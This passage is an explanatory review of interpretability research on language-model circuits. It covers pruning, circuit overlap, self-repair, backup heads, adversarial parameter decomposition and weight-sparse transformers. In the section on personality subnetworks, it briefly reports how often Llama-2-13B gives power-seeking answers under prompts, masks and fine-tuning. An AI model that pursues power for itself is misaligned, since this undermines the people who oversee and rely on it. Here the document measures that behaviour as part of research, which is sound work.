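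This looks like a core, at least for circuits that DiscoGP finds. Chen and colleagues reply that it looks like one only when IOI is treated as a single task. IOI prompts follow two templates. In one, the subject is the first of the two names ("Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to"), and in the other it is the second. When they searched for a circuit for each template separately, they found sparse, accurate circuits that contained none of the three edges.

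Franco and colleagues, whom Bayat Makou and colleagues cite, found that IOI prompts with different templates produce systematically different circuits, which gives the reply some support. But splitting the task also makes it easier, because the answer is always the second name in the first template and always the first name in the other. A circuit could get every prompt in its template right by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice. Testing each circuit on the other template would show whether it does this, since a circuit that relied on position would choose the wrong name nearly every time.

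The three edges raise a different doubt. They run from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 of layer 10, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, a head that suppresses the correct name in the intact model, yet in the three-edge circuit it somehow supplies the right answer.

This could happen if the circuit simply counts names. The chain carries information about which words to suppress but not about where the head should attend, so the head's attention should spread evenly over the prompt. Suppose the head lowers a name's score by c each time the name appears. "John" appears twice and drops by 2c, while "Mary" appears once and drops by c, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. In the intact model, by contrast, the name movers attend to the correct name and copy it. Mentioning "Mary" a second time would test whether the circuit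 counts names, because the chain should then lower both scores equally.

The three edges may therefore recur because they rank two names correctly with very few edges, which is what the search selects for. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe the recurring edges as "highly robust or essentially indispensable". Being robust and being indispensable imply very different things about the dense network, since a shortcut can be robust under pruning without being how the network normally does the task.

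Chen and colleagues also cut the three edges in the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. They emphasise that no single edge is indispensable, but the model also seems to have a core, since it fails after losing two of its 32,500 edges. The result is hard to explain either way, because the three edges form a single chain that one cut already breaks. It needs an independent check before it can support either conclusion.

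### What the circuit has to reproduce

Overlap between circuits also depends on how much of the model's output they must match. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with two fidelity losses. Under one, the circuit only had to give the right answer, and under the other it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The second task in the table is completing a variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

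| Task and requirement | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in every run | Average circuit size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, right answer | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI, all probabilities | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python, right answer | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python, all probabilities | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

Nearly half of an average circuit appeared in every run when the circuits had to match all the probabilities. The share was 11% for IOI and 19% for the Python task when they only had to give the right answer. ACDC also tries to match all the probabilities, and about half of its average IOI circuit appeared in every run. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested attention heads, and 174 edges out of an average of 353 survived every time. When they set signals to zero instead of replacing them, 302 edges out of 2,195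 survived.

If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other, as happens with duplicate units in greedy pruning.

Pruning therefore finds different subgraphs partly because the question is underspecified. Many subgraphs can rank "Mary" above "John", but fewer can also reproduce the probabilities of thousands of other words. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the overlap is higher because matching all the probabilities preserves edges that maintain the network's general output, rather than edges that do the task. This is plausible because Li and Subramani's circuits for different tasks shared many components. Testing the 226 common IOI edges on unrelated prompts would help show which explanation is right.

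### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can consist of different edges and still carry out the same steps. Suppose 20 searches of the five-unit layer from earlier each keep the B unit and one of the four interchangeable A units. B will appear in all 20 circuits, but it is very unlikely that any single A unit will. Their intersection would then contain only B, even though every circuit represents A and A matters more. A small intersection is therefore weak evidence that circuits have no function in common.

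Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for common function in five Pythia models. The models read a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and had to continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits. The last column of the table shows how much of a circuit's accuracy remained when they kept only the edges found in all five conditions.

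| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges common to all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, which might suggest a separate mechanism for rare words. To test this, the researchers added the edges found for only one band to those common to all conditions. The added edges helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Alone, the added edges scored zero, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three runs.

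The strict intersection was a poor guide to what the circuits needed, especially in the largest model. But edges found in at least three of the five conditions restored at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest. These edges included the heads that earlier research had identified as the copying mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the sequence to the word being copied belonged to the common core.

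Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC samples from a family of different edge sets that implement the same computation. A control experiment strengthens this conclusion by showing that their method can distinguish circuits that compute different things. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The method detected the difference in both the edges and their function. The study can't rule out differences at finer levels, such as separate features within one attention head.

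How much two circuits seem to agree also depends on how researchers test them. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, even if the search chose only one. For the common core in Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points over keeping only the chosen edges. Overlap also depends on whether researchers compare edges or components. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits shared only 4.1% of their edges but 64.2% of their components. Much of the component overlap would be expected by chance, because the circuits contained 67.7% and 73.0% of all components, and random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%.

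Li and Subramani also measured how much of a single example's circuit consists of parts that recur in at least half of the task's examples. With attribution patching, the share was typically 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. The same task can therefore seem to have a stable mechanism when analysed by heads and MLP blocks, but a different one for almost every input when analysed by neurons.

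### When several explanations pass every test

An explanation is identifiable if the tests leave only one candidate. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues that exhaustively checked whether explanations of small networks trained on logical functions are identifiable. Some researchers find a circuit and then work out what it computes, while others propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues found that neither approach gives a unique answer. Several circuits made no errors, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network's internal causes and effects. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

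Telling different algorithms apart is a deeper problem than choosing between interchangeable edges. For example, two algorithms can compute "exactly one of a and b is true". The first checks that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. The second checks for "a without b" or "b without a". They always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. Intervening on those steps should help to tell them apart, but Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that several algorithms can pass even causal tests.

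It is less certain whether the same is true of large language models. Those networks were small enough to check every candidate, which isn't possible in a model with thousands of edges. The Pythia results show that edge sets are still not unique in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but those sets seemed to implement one computation, so the results don't show that several algorithms fit a large model equally well.

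### Do personality masks uncover existing structure?

Some researchers draw stronger conclusions from pruning for one behaviour. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, argue that language models already contain a separate subnetwork for each of several personalities, and that pruning uncovers it. They run text written in one persona through a model and score each weight by

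score = |w| · average size of the incoming activation

This score is close to Wanda's. For each output neuron, the method keeps the highest-scoring weights and sets the rest to zero, without any training. For opposing personas, a variant favours weights whose incoming activations differ between the two.

The masks change the model's behaviour. On a test of power-seeking answers, Llama-2-13B scored 41.0% when a prompt described the persona, 51.5% with the basic mask and 56.5% with the best contrastive mask. The fine-tuned model scored 64.0%. Since masking removes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged, the model's existing weights must be enough to produce the pruned model's answers.

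The intact model may not use the surviving weights as a unit when it adopts the persona. Choosing the mask may have created the behaviour, as with supermasks, and the choice here was based on the persona's own text.

Two of Ye and colleagues' measurements weaken the case for separate subnetworks. Masks for opposite personality traits, such as introversion and extroversion, differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average. In a middle layer, the activations of models pruned for two neighbouring personality types had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to each other but only 0.44 to those of the unpruned model. Most of the change in that layer therefore came from something the two masks shared, possibly the general effect of removing so many weights.

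Overlap alone is a poor measure of whether two subnetworks do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found nearly disjoint masks that gave the same answers, while Ye and colleagues found nearly identical masks that produced different behaviour. A small difference between masks could matter because a few weights can have a large effect.

To test the personality claim directly, an experimenter could give the intact model a persona through a prompt, remove the few weights that appear only in that persona's mask, and measure how much the persona weakens. If removing the same number of comparable weights elsewhere weakened the persona as much, there would be little reason to think the mask had found the part of the model responsible for it.

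## Backup parts, and tests that remove many parts at once

Removing a persona's weights from the intact model is a fair test only if no other weights can produce the persona in their place. If others can, the persona will remain, and the weights that normally produce it will look unimportant. The same problem affects every test that measures a part's importance by what happens without it, including most pruning rules.

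### Two parts, either of which is enough

Suppose a network answers correctly when its output is 1, and either of two parts, P and Q, can supply that 1. The parts could be duplicates that both always write 1, with a later layer capping the total at 1. Or Q could be a backup that writes only what P leaves missing, so it writes 0 as long as P works.

| Parts removed | Output if P and Q are duplicates | Output if Q is a backup | What the backup writes |
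|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | |

When either of two parts is enough on its own, as in an OR gate, ablating one at a time changes nothing, so single ablation makes both look unimportant. Progressive pruning removes whichever part it tests first, then keeps the other because it now looks essential.

The mistake is more serious if Q is a backup. If pruning tests P first, it removes the part that produced the answer and keeps one that wrote nothing in the intact network. The output doesn't show whether Q is a duplicate or a backup, because both cases give the same output in every row of the table. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what each part writes while the network is intact.

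Removing P and Q together would show that the network needs at least one of them, but a researcher rarely knows which parts to group. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

### Self-repair in language models

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. They suspected that these arose from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

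They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers can react. They used the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts as replacements.

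For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the model's middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

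Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in models that use it. Self-repair also doesn't always involve a backup like Q. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLP layers lowering the answer's score less than usual, and no part had taken over the ablated layer's work.

Ablating a whole layer is a large disturbance. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead, in several families of models. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of the general text on which the model was trained. They defined

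self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the logit rose after the ablation.

Circuit searches based on ablation can still work, and one reason is that later layers only partly compensate for what was removed. McGrath and colleagues, who began their study because they wanted to automate such a search, point out that ablation leaves some signal as long as compensation stays below 100%. But this signal can rank parts in the wrong order. Suppose one head contributes 1.0 logits and later layers restore 70% of that when it is ablated, while another contributes 0.5 and later layers restore none of it. Ablation then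 gives the first head an importance of 0.3 and the second 0.5, so a pruning rule based on these scores would remove the first head before the second, even though the first contributes more.

Some self-repair needs no other head or MLP layer at all. Before a language model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor that grows with the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. If S is the scaling factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, and no later component responds, then

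change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. On the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, resample ablation reduced the scaling factor for 91% of the tokens, and zero ablation reduced it for all of them. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer, could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping. Pruning a head also sets its output to zero, so a rule that measures damage directly could mistake a helpful head for a harmful one.

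### Removing the main parts first

A backup's importance becomes visible only when the part it replaces is gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use this to search for backups. The researcher supplies a set of main parts, S. The method then measures how much removing another part, u, changes the output probabilities, once with S present and once with S already removed. The score is the growth in that effect:

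score(u) = effect of removing u without S − effect of removing u with S present

A part that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and a backup scores high. Scoring each candidate takes only two extra runs of the model, so trying every combination is unnecessary.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can't always replace this procedure. A completely dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, slope and zero effect when removed alone. No score built only from those quantities can tell them apart. This includes first-order scores like the one Michel and colleagues used to prune heads.

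A test of the method on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small used a classification of attention heads with three main name movers and eight backups. The model preferred the correct name by 2.57 logits, and removing the three name movers changed this by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

The new score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model and 50% for random ranking. About eight of the 133 other heads still rank above a backup on average, so the list needs checking.

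Some of this success is expected, because researchers had originally identified the backups by a similar procedure. A control experiment gives stronger evidence. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. When they used the 16 best-matched sets in place of the name movers, the ranking was right only 40% of the time on average. The method therefore detects a relation between particular heads, not just a general response to damage. The heads it selected also compensated for the missing name movers. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the selected heads at their normal outputs, the model's preference for the correct name fell sharply.

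In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding the heads the method found made circuits more complete than adding the same number of random heads did. This is a weak test, since most heads are irrelevant to a given task. The method also requires the main parts as input, and someone pruning an unfamiliar network doesn't know them.

### Backups that were active all along

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main parts fail. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating parts were already active, and that the amount of apparent repair depends on the size of the intervention.

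Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in a single detail and had the opposite truth value. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers adjusted the strength of these core neurons' signal, λ, instead of deleting the neurons. At λ = 1 the neurons behave normally, at λ = −1 they take the values they have on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 they sit halfway between the two. At each strength, the researchers measured how much other neurons and directions later in the network contributed to the verdict.

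If a backup switches on when the signal fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions mostly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ measures how the rest responds to them. Of 81 directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, γ was negative, so the direction works against the core signal. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variation in contributions at two intermediate strengths, depending on the model.

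Suppose a core neuron contributes 4λ and a counterweight contributes −2λ. In the intact model λ is 1, so the total is 2. Setting λ to 0 removes both the neuron's 4 and the counterweight's −2. The total falls to 0, a drop of 2 rather than 4, so half of the loss seems to have been repaired even though nothing has replaced the neuron. Ablation does not underestimate the neuron here, because 2 is exactly how much the verdict depends on it once the counterweight's response is included. The late MLP layers in Chinchilla may work in a similar way.

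A counterweight can also look dormant. If its own contribution is 2 and γ is −2, it adds 0 in the intact model and 2 when the core signal is gone. Conditional co-ablation would probably classify it as a backup that had switched on, although its response to the signal never changed.

Zero, mean and resample ablation leave different amounts of signal, and the amounts vary by prompt. This could explain some of the noise in Rushing and Nanda's results. It also suggests that compression that only weakens a part, as quantisation does, should trigger less compensation than removing the part.

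The evidence for a universal rule is limited. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights among them is weak evidence about other directions. The response also levelled off when they pushed λ well below −1. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight line, all seven as counterweights, so there may be other kinds of backup.

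### Searching for the most harmful removals

Conditional co-ablation can't find the main parts itself, and it is limited to parts such as heads, which may each have several functions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* with adversarial parameter decomposition, which learns its own parts and uses an optimiser to find the most harmful combination of removals.

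The method has two predecessors from 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition introduced the idea of splitting a network's weights into pieces so that each input uses only a few of them. Stochastic parameter decomposition did this with less compute and tested the pieces by removing them at random. Both focused mainly on toy models.

The new method begins by writing each weight matrix as a sum:

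W = **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term **uv**ᵀ is a rank-one matrix that responds to one input direction, **v**, and writes in one output direction, **u**. There can be more terms than the original matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of these terms, and training keeps it small.

A piece can span several units, which solves one of the problems with pruning duplicates. In the five-unit example, the output weights of the four A units can form one piece and B's weight another. Removing one piece at a time then correctly ranks A above B.

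Next, an auxiliary network estimates the importance g, from 0 to 1, of each piece at each position in a text. Training penalises high values so that as few pieces as possible count as important for any one input. Pieces that are important very often incur an extra penalty, which discourages a single piece from combining unrelated functions.

The method then checks these estimates by weakening the pieces. It multiplies each one by

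m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is also 1 and the piece stays whole. If g is 0, m equals r, so the piece can be absent, present or anything in between. The output should stay close to the original model's for *every* choice of r. Since nobody can test every choice, training uses some random values and others that an optimiser adjusts to make the output as wrong as possible. Δ always counts as unimportant, so the output has to withstand its removal too.

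An ordinary mask tests only the case where everything outside the mask is removed, so it can miss parts that cancel each other. Suppose one part adds 2 points to the right answer, another adds 3 to a wrong answer, and a third subtracts 3 from that wrong answer. Removing the last two together changes nothing, so an ordinary mask can drop both. But if only the subtracting part is removed, the wrong answer wins by 3 to 2. The optimiser can find this combination, so the output probabilities stay unchanged only if both parts are counted as important.

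The test is less informative about true substitutes. With P and Q, marking either one alone as important is enough, because the output stays at 1 whatever happens to the other. The test rules out the conclusion that neither part matters, but it can't show which one the network normally uses.

Random removal has trouble finding harmful combinations because they are a tiny share of all possible combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two decompositions that differed only in whether they used adversarial removal. The one that used it preserved the model's performance better, especially when the unimportant pieces were almost entirely removed.

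### A decomposition of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back. The decomposition used 9,972 pieces. On average, 205 of them (2.1%) were important at any one position in a text.

Redundancy here depends on the input, whereas ordinary pruning has to choose one mask for all inputs. Nearly 98% of the pieces may be unnecessary for predicting a particular token, but the model uses almost 10,000 of them across its training text, so a part that can be removed for one input may be essential for another.

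The decomposition is approximate. The original model's loss was 2.71, and removing Δ while keeping all the pieces raised it to 2.72. Randomly weakening the unimportant pieces raised it to 2.84, and removing them raised it to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after only about 12% of its training, so the supposedly unimportant pieces together contribute to its performance.

The worst combinations of removals do much more damage. After 20 steps of searching for them, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83. After 80 steps it was 3.84, and after 160 it was 25.3, a complete failure. The method therefore still counts some sets of pieces as unimportant even though removing them would wreck the output.

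As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece that responded to the opening characters of emoticons. They changed its output direction to promote the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit shows that the piece responds selectively to emoticons, but it does not show what the piece's original output contributed.

### Small graphs that fail the test

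Even 205 pieces per position are too many to study by hand, so Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the decomposition further for single predictions. In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". They kept the pieces fixed and searched for the smallest set that still predicted "her", once with adversarial and random removal and once with an ordinary mask. Each search produced a graph of the surviving pieces and the connections between them. The table shows the probability of "her" under three treatments of the pieces outside each graph.

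| Search method | Pieces kept | Others all removed | Others randomly weakened | Most harmful removal found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Ordinary mask | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six-piece graph is easy to read. One path carries the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes object pronouns. The graph also works on a new sentence, "The lady lost her crown", so someone looking for the core of this behaviour could easily accept it as the answer.

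But the graph fails completely when the optimiser chooses which of the other pieces to remove. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six pieces are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress other paths in the model that would predict different words. Those paths are absent when all the other pieces are removed. A search that used random but not adversarial removal produced a 14-piece graph that failed just as badly.

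The small graph is still right about the pieces it contains, since they match the two strongest paths in the larger graph almost exactly. One of them is an attention piece that carries the female attribute, and removing it from the original model changes the model's top prediction to "his". But a reader who saw only the small graph could wrongly conclude that the other pieces don't matter.

Two details complicate this comparison. The search that found six pieces penalized the number of pieces about eleven times more strongly than the other search did, so adversarial removal can't account for all of the difference in size. Bushnaq and colleagues also treat the small graphs' tendency to outperform the original model as further evidence that they are unfaithful, but the 150-piece graph also gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is removed. Both searches rewarded a high probability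 for one word, so either is likely to produce overconfidence.

Another example, in which the model must close an angle bracket, gives a fairer comparison because the penalties differed by only a factor of two. Adversarial pruning kept 158 pieces and the ordinary mask kept 14. The 14-piece graph also predicted the bracket correctly but failed under adversarial removal.

The bracket example also gives evidence that doesn't depend on the optimiser. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the larger graph's second-layer attention output pieces from the original model, and the probability of the correct bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same pieces from the graph, with everything outside the graph also gone, the probability stayed at about 1.000. These pieces would therefore look dispensable under an ordinary mask, even though the intact model depends on them heavily. Under adversarial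 removal, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result from the original model.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects any method that looks for a subnetwork by masking without adversarial removal. This would include the learned masks used to find circuits that do the same task with few shared edges. Their evidence is a handful of predictions in one small model, but their reasoning is general. A pruned network only has to work without the removed parts, so it need not show how the dense network works with them present.

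### How strict the test should be

Requiring that pieces be removable in any combination also rules out a kind of fake decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one that invents a separate piece for every input, where each piece reproduces the right output for its own input when all the others are removed. This decomposition would score perfectly under an ordinary mask, although it is just a lookup table and reveals nothing about the model. It fails when other pieces remain, because they interfere.

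The requirement also allows explanations to be combined. If one set of pieces explains the model's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Without this property, a researcher can't build an account of the whole network from explanations of single predictions.

Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, however. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add a small error of +0.1 or −0.1 to an output. With random signs, the errors mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about 1. An optimiser that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 5, which could change the answer even though no single circuit matters. To limit this when evaluating a decomposition, the method makes the optimiser use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find general faults. That isn't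 possible when pruning for one prompt, so there the optimiser can remove only pieces that were important somewhere on that prompt. Even so, some of the 150 pieces in the "her" graph may be there only to guard against unlikely combinations of small errors.

Nobody has established how much robustness is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring a decomposition to withstand the removals that people would realistically want to make, for example when editing a model. This standard is sensible for editing, but it makes the number of pieces in an explanation depend partly on its purpose.

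The method also assumes that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights, that they consist of simple pieces, and that each input needs only a few of them. Even if these assumptions hold, the method may not give a unique answer. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between the best-matching pieces was 0.28, far above the 0.01 for untrained pieces but far below 1. The researchers suggest that many equally faithful decompositions may exist.

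The method's most immediate limit is scale. Judging by its published dimensions, the auxiliary network that estimates importance has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it was used to study. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger auxiliary networks and possibly more steps of adversarial search. They have not yet tried the method on a model close in size to the 7-billion-parameter one in which McGrath and colleagues measured the Hydra effect.

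## Networks trained to be sparse from the start

Adversarial parameter decomposition takes a dense network apart after training has spread its computations over many weights. The alternative is to hold most weights at zero during training, which limits this spreading. A neuron with few connections cannot easily share a concept with hundreds of others, so each behaviour should end up in a small circuit that pruning can isolate.

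Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small, sparse language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. This is magnitude pruning applied throughout training, and a zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The networks start dense, and the share of nonzero weights usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

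Hooker and colleagues also removed weights from their image classifiers gradually during training, but they kept at least a tenth of them. Gao and colleagues kept a much smaller share and also made their networks wider. Widening a network while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, which leaves fewer connections per neuron, improved the model's predictions and made its circuits smaller. Making a network sparser without widening it also shrank its circuits but made its predictions worse.

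### Sixteen times fewer connections

To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They then pruned the model for each task with a learned mask, leaving its weights unchanged. The mask covered single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and individual reads from and writes to the residual stream. These are much finer units than whole heads and MLP blocks. The search minimised

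task loss + k × number of units kept

and fixed every deleted unit at its average activity on the training text. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

At this standard, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models with a similar pretraining loss. An edge is a nonzero weight between two units in the circuit. Counting edges favours sparse models, because their circuits could have far fewer edges even with the same number of units. If ten units take input from ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only a few.

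In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a finished network, the image transformer DeiT-III, using Wanda to remove 70% or 90% of its weights. Zhang then retrained it and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 image categories. The pruned models' circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense model's, but slightly more units. The dense model's circuits contained an average of 15.0% of all units in the network, and the pruned models' contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. Retraining without pruning also enlarged the circuits, though by less.

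Sparse training may therefore simplify a network in a way that later pruning does not, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, including the type of data and the share of weights removed. A fairer test would be to prune one of Gao and colleagues' dense models to the same number of nonzero weights as a sparse one, then compare how many units their circuits contain.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary. When they fixed a circuit's units at their average activity and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits in the sparse models were both sufficient and necessary by these tests.

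### Closing a string and counting brackets

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues traced the whole circuit, which has 12 units and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
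3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

This account treats the signal the head searches with as a constant. To check that, the researchers fixed the signal at one value for all the training text. This raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the signal did. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Some of the units responded to the same thing in ordinary code as in the task, but others did not.

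A circuit for closing nested lists gives better evidence about the unpruned network because it predicted one of that network's mistakes. In this circuit, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. A later head compares the average with a threshold, which determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. If the unpruned network works this way, it should close too few brackets when a nested list is long, and it did.

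Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may also average. This is weaker evidence than the result for the sparse model, because long lists could confuse a dense model for other reasons.

### What a bridge to a dense model would have to show

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros waste most of their capacity. Barez and colleagues still describe it as difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues themselves consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones. Much of the method's value therefore depends on whether a sparse model's circuits reveal anything about a dense model.

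Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting the same tokens, with a correlation about as strong as that between dense models trained from different seeds. But networks can make the same mistakes with quite different parts, and relating those parts then requires a translation between them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) studied sparse activity by training a model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block could be active at once. When they trained a dense block to reproduce what the sparse one did, each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons.

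Gao and colleagues' bridges are a way to learn this translation. Before each attention and MLP block, one small network converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. The researchers trained the sparse model together with its bridges to meet three requirements in addition to predicting text:

- Each conversion should be accurate.
- A run that starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one should give the dense model's predictions.
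- A run that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one should do so too.

They then edited a single channel in a sparse model and translated the edit to a dense model. In a prompt with a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's "quotation type" channel to its value for a single-quoted string. The translated edit sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. A similar edit had a smaller effect on another task, deciding whether a line should end in a colon.

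The dense model therefore has a direction that carries the type of quotation mark and influences its answer. This doesn't show that the dense model finds and copies this information by the same steps as the sparse model. An experimenter could obtain such a direction without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's activations for one kind of mark from those for the other. Training also covered few of the ways to combine the two models. Each of the eight attention and MLP blocks in a four-layer model can be sparse or dense, which gives 256 combinations, but training used only those that switch models once.

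The string circuit would carry over only if each step had a counterpart in the dense model. In that case, disrupting the translated "opening mark" signal should stop the dense model's attention from finding the mark. Reversing the translated "type" signal should leave attention where it is and change only the answer. Removing the whole translated circuit should destroy the behaviour. Training a second sparse model from a different seed and connecting it to the same dense model would also help, by showing whether it leads to the same mechanism.

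### When a readable circuit is unfaithful

A researcher has to know that the pruned circuit accurately describes the sparse model before asking whether that model resembles a dense one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet a stricter standard, which requires the result to stay the same when the deleted units take any value they have on other text. In early tests, this standard was much harder to meet than one that fixes the deleted units at their averages.

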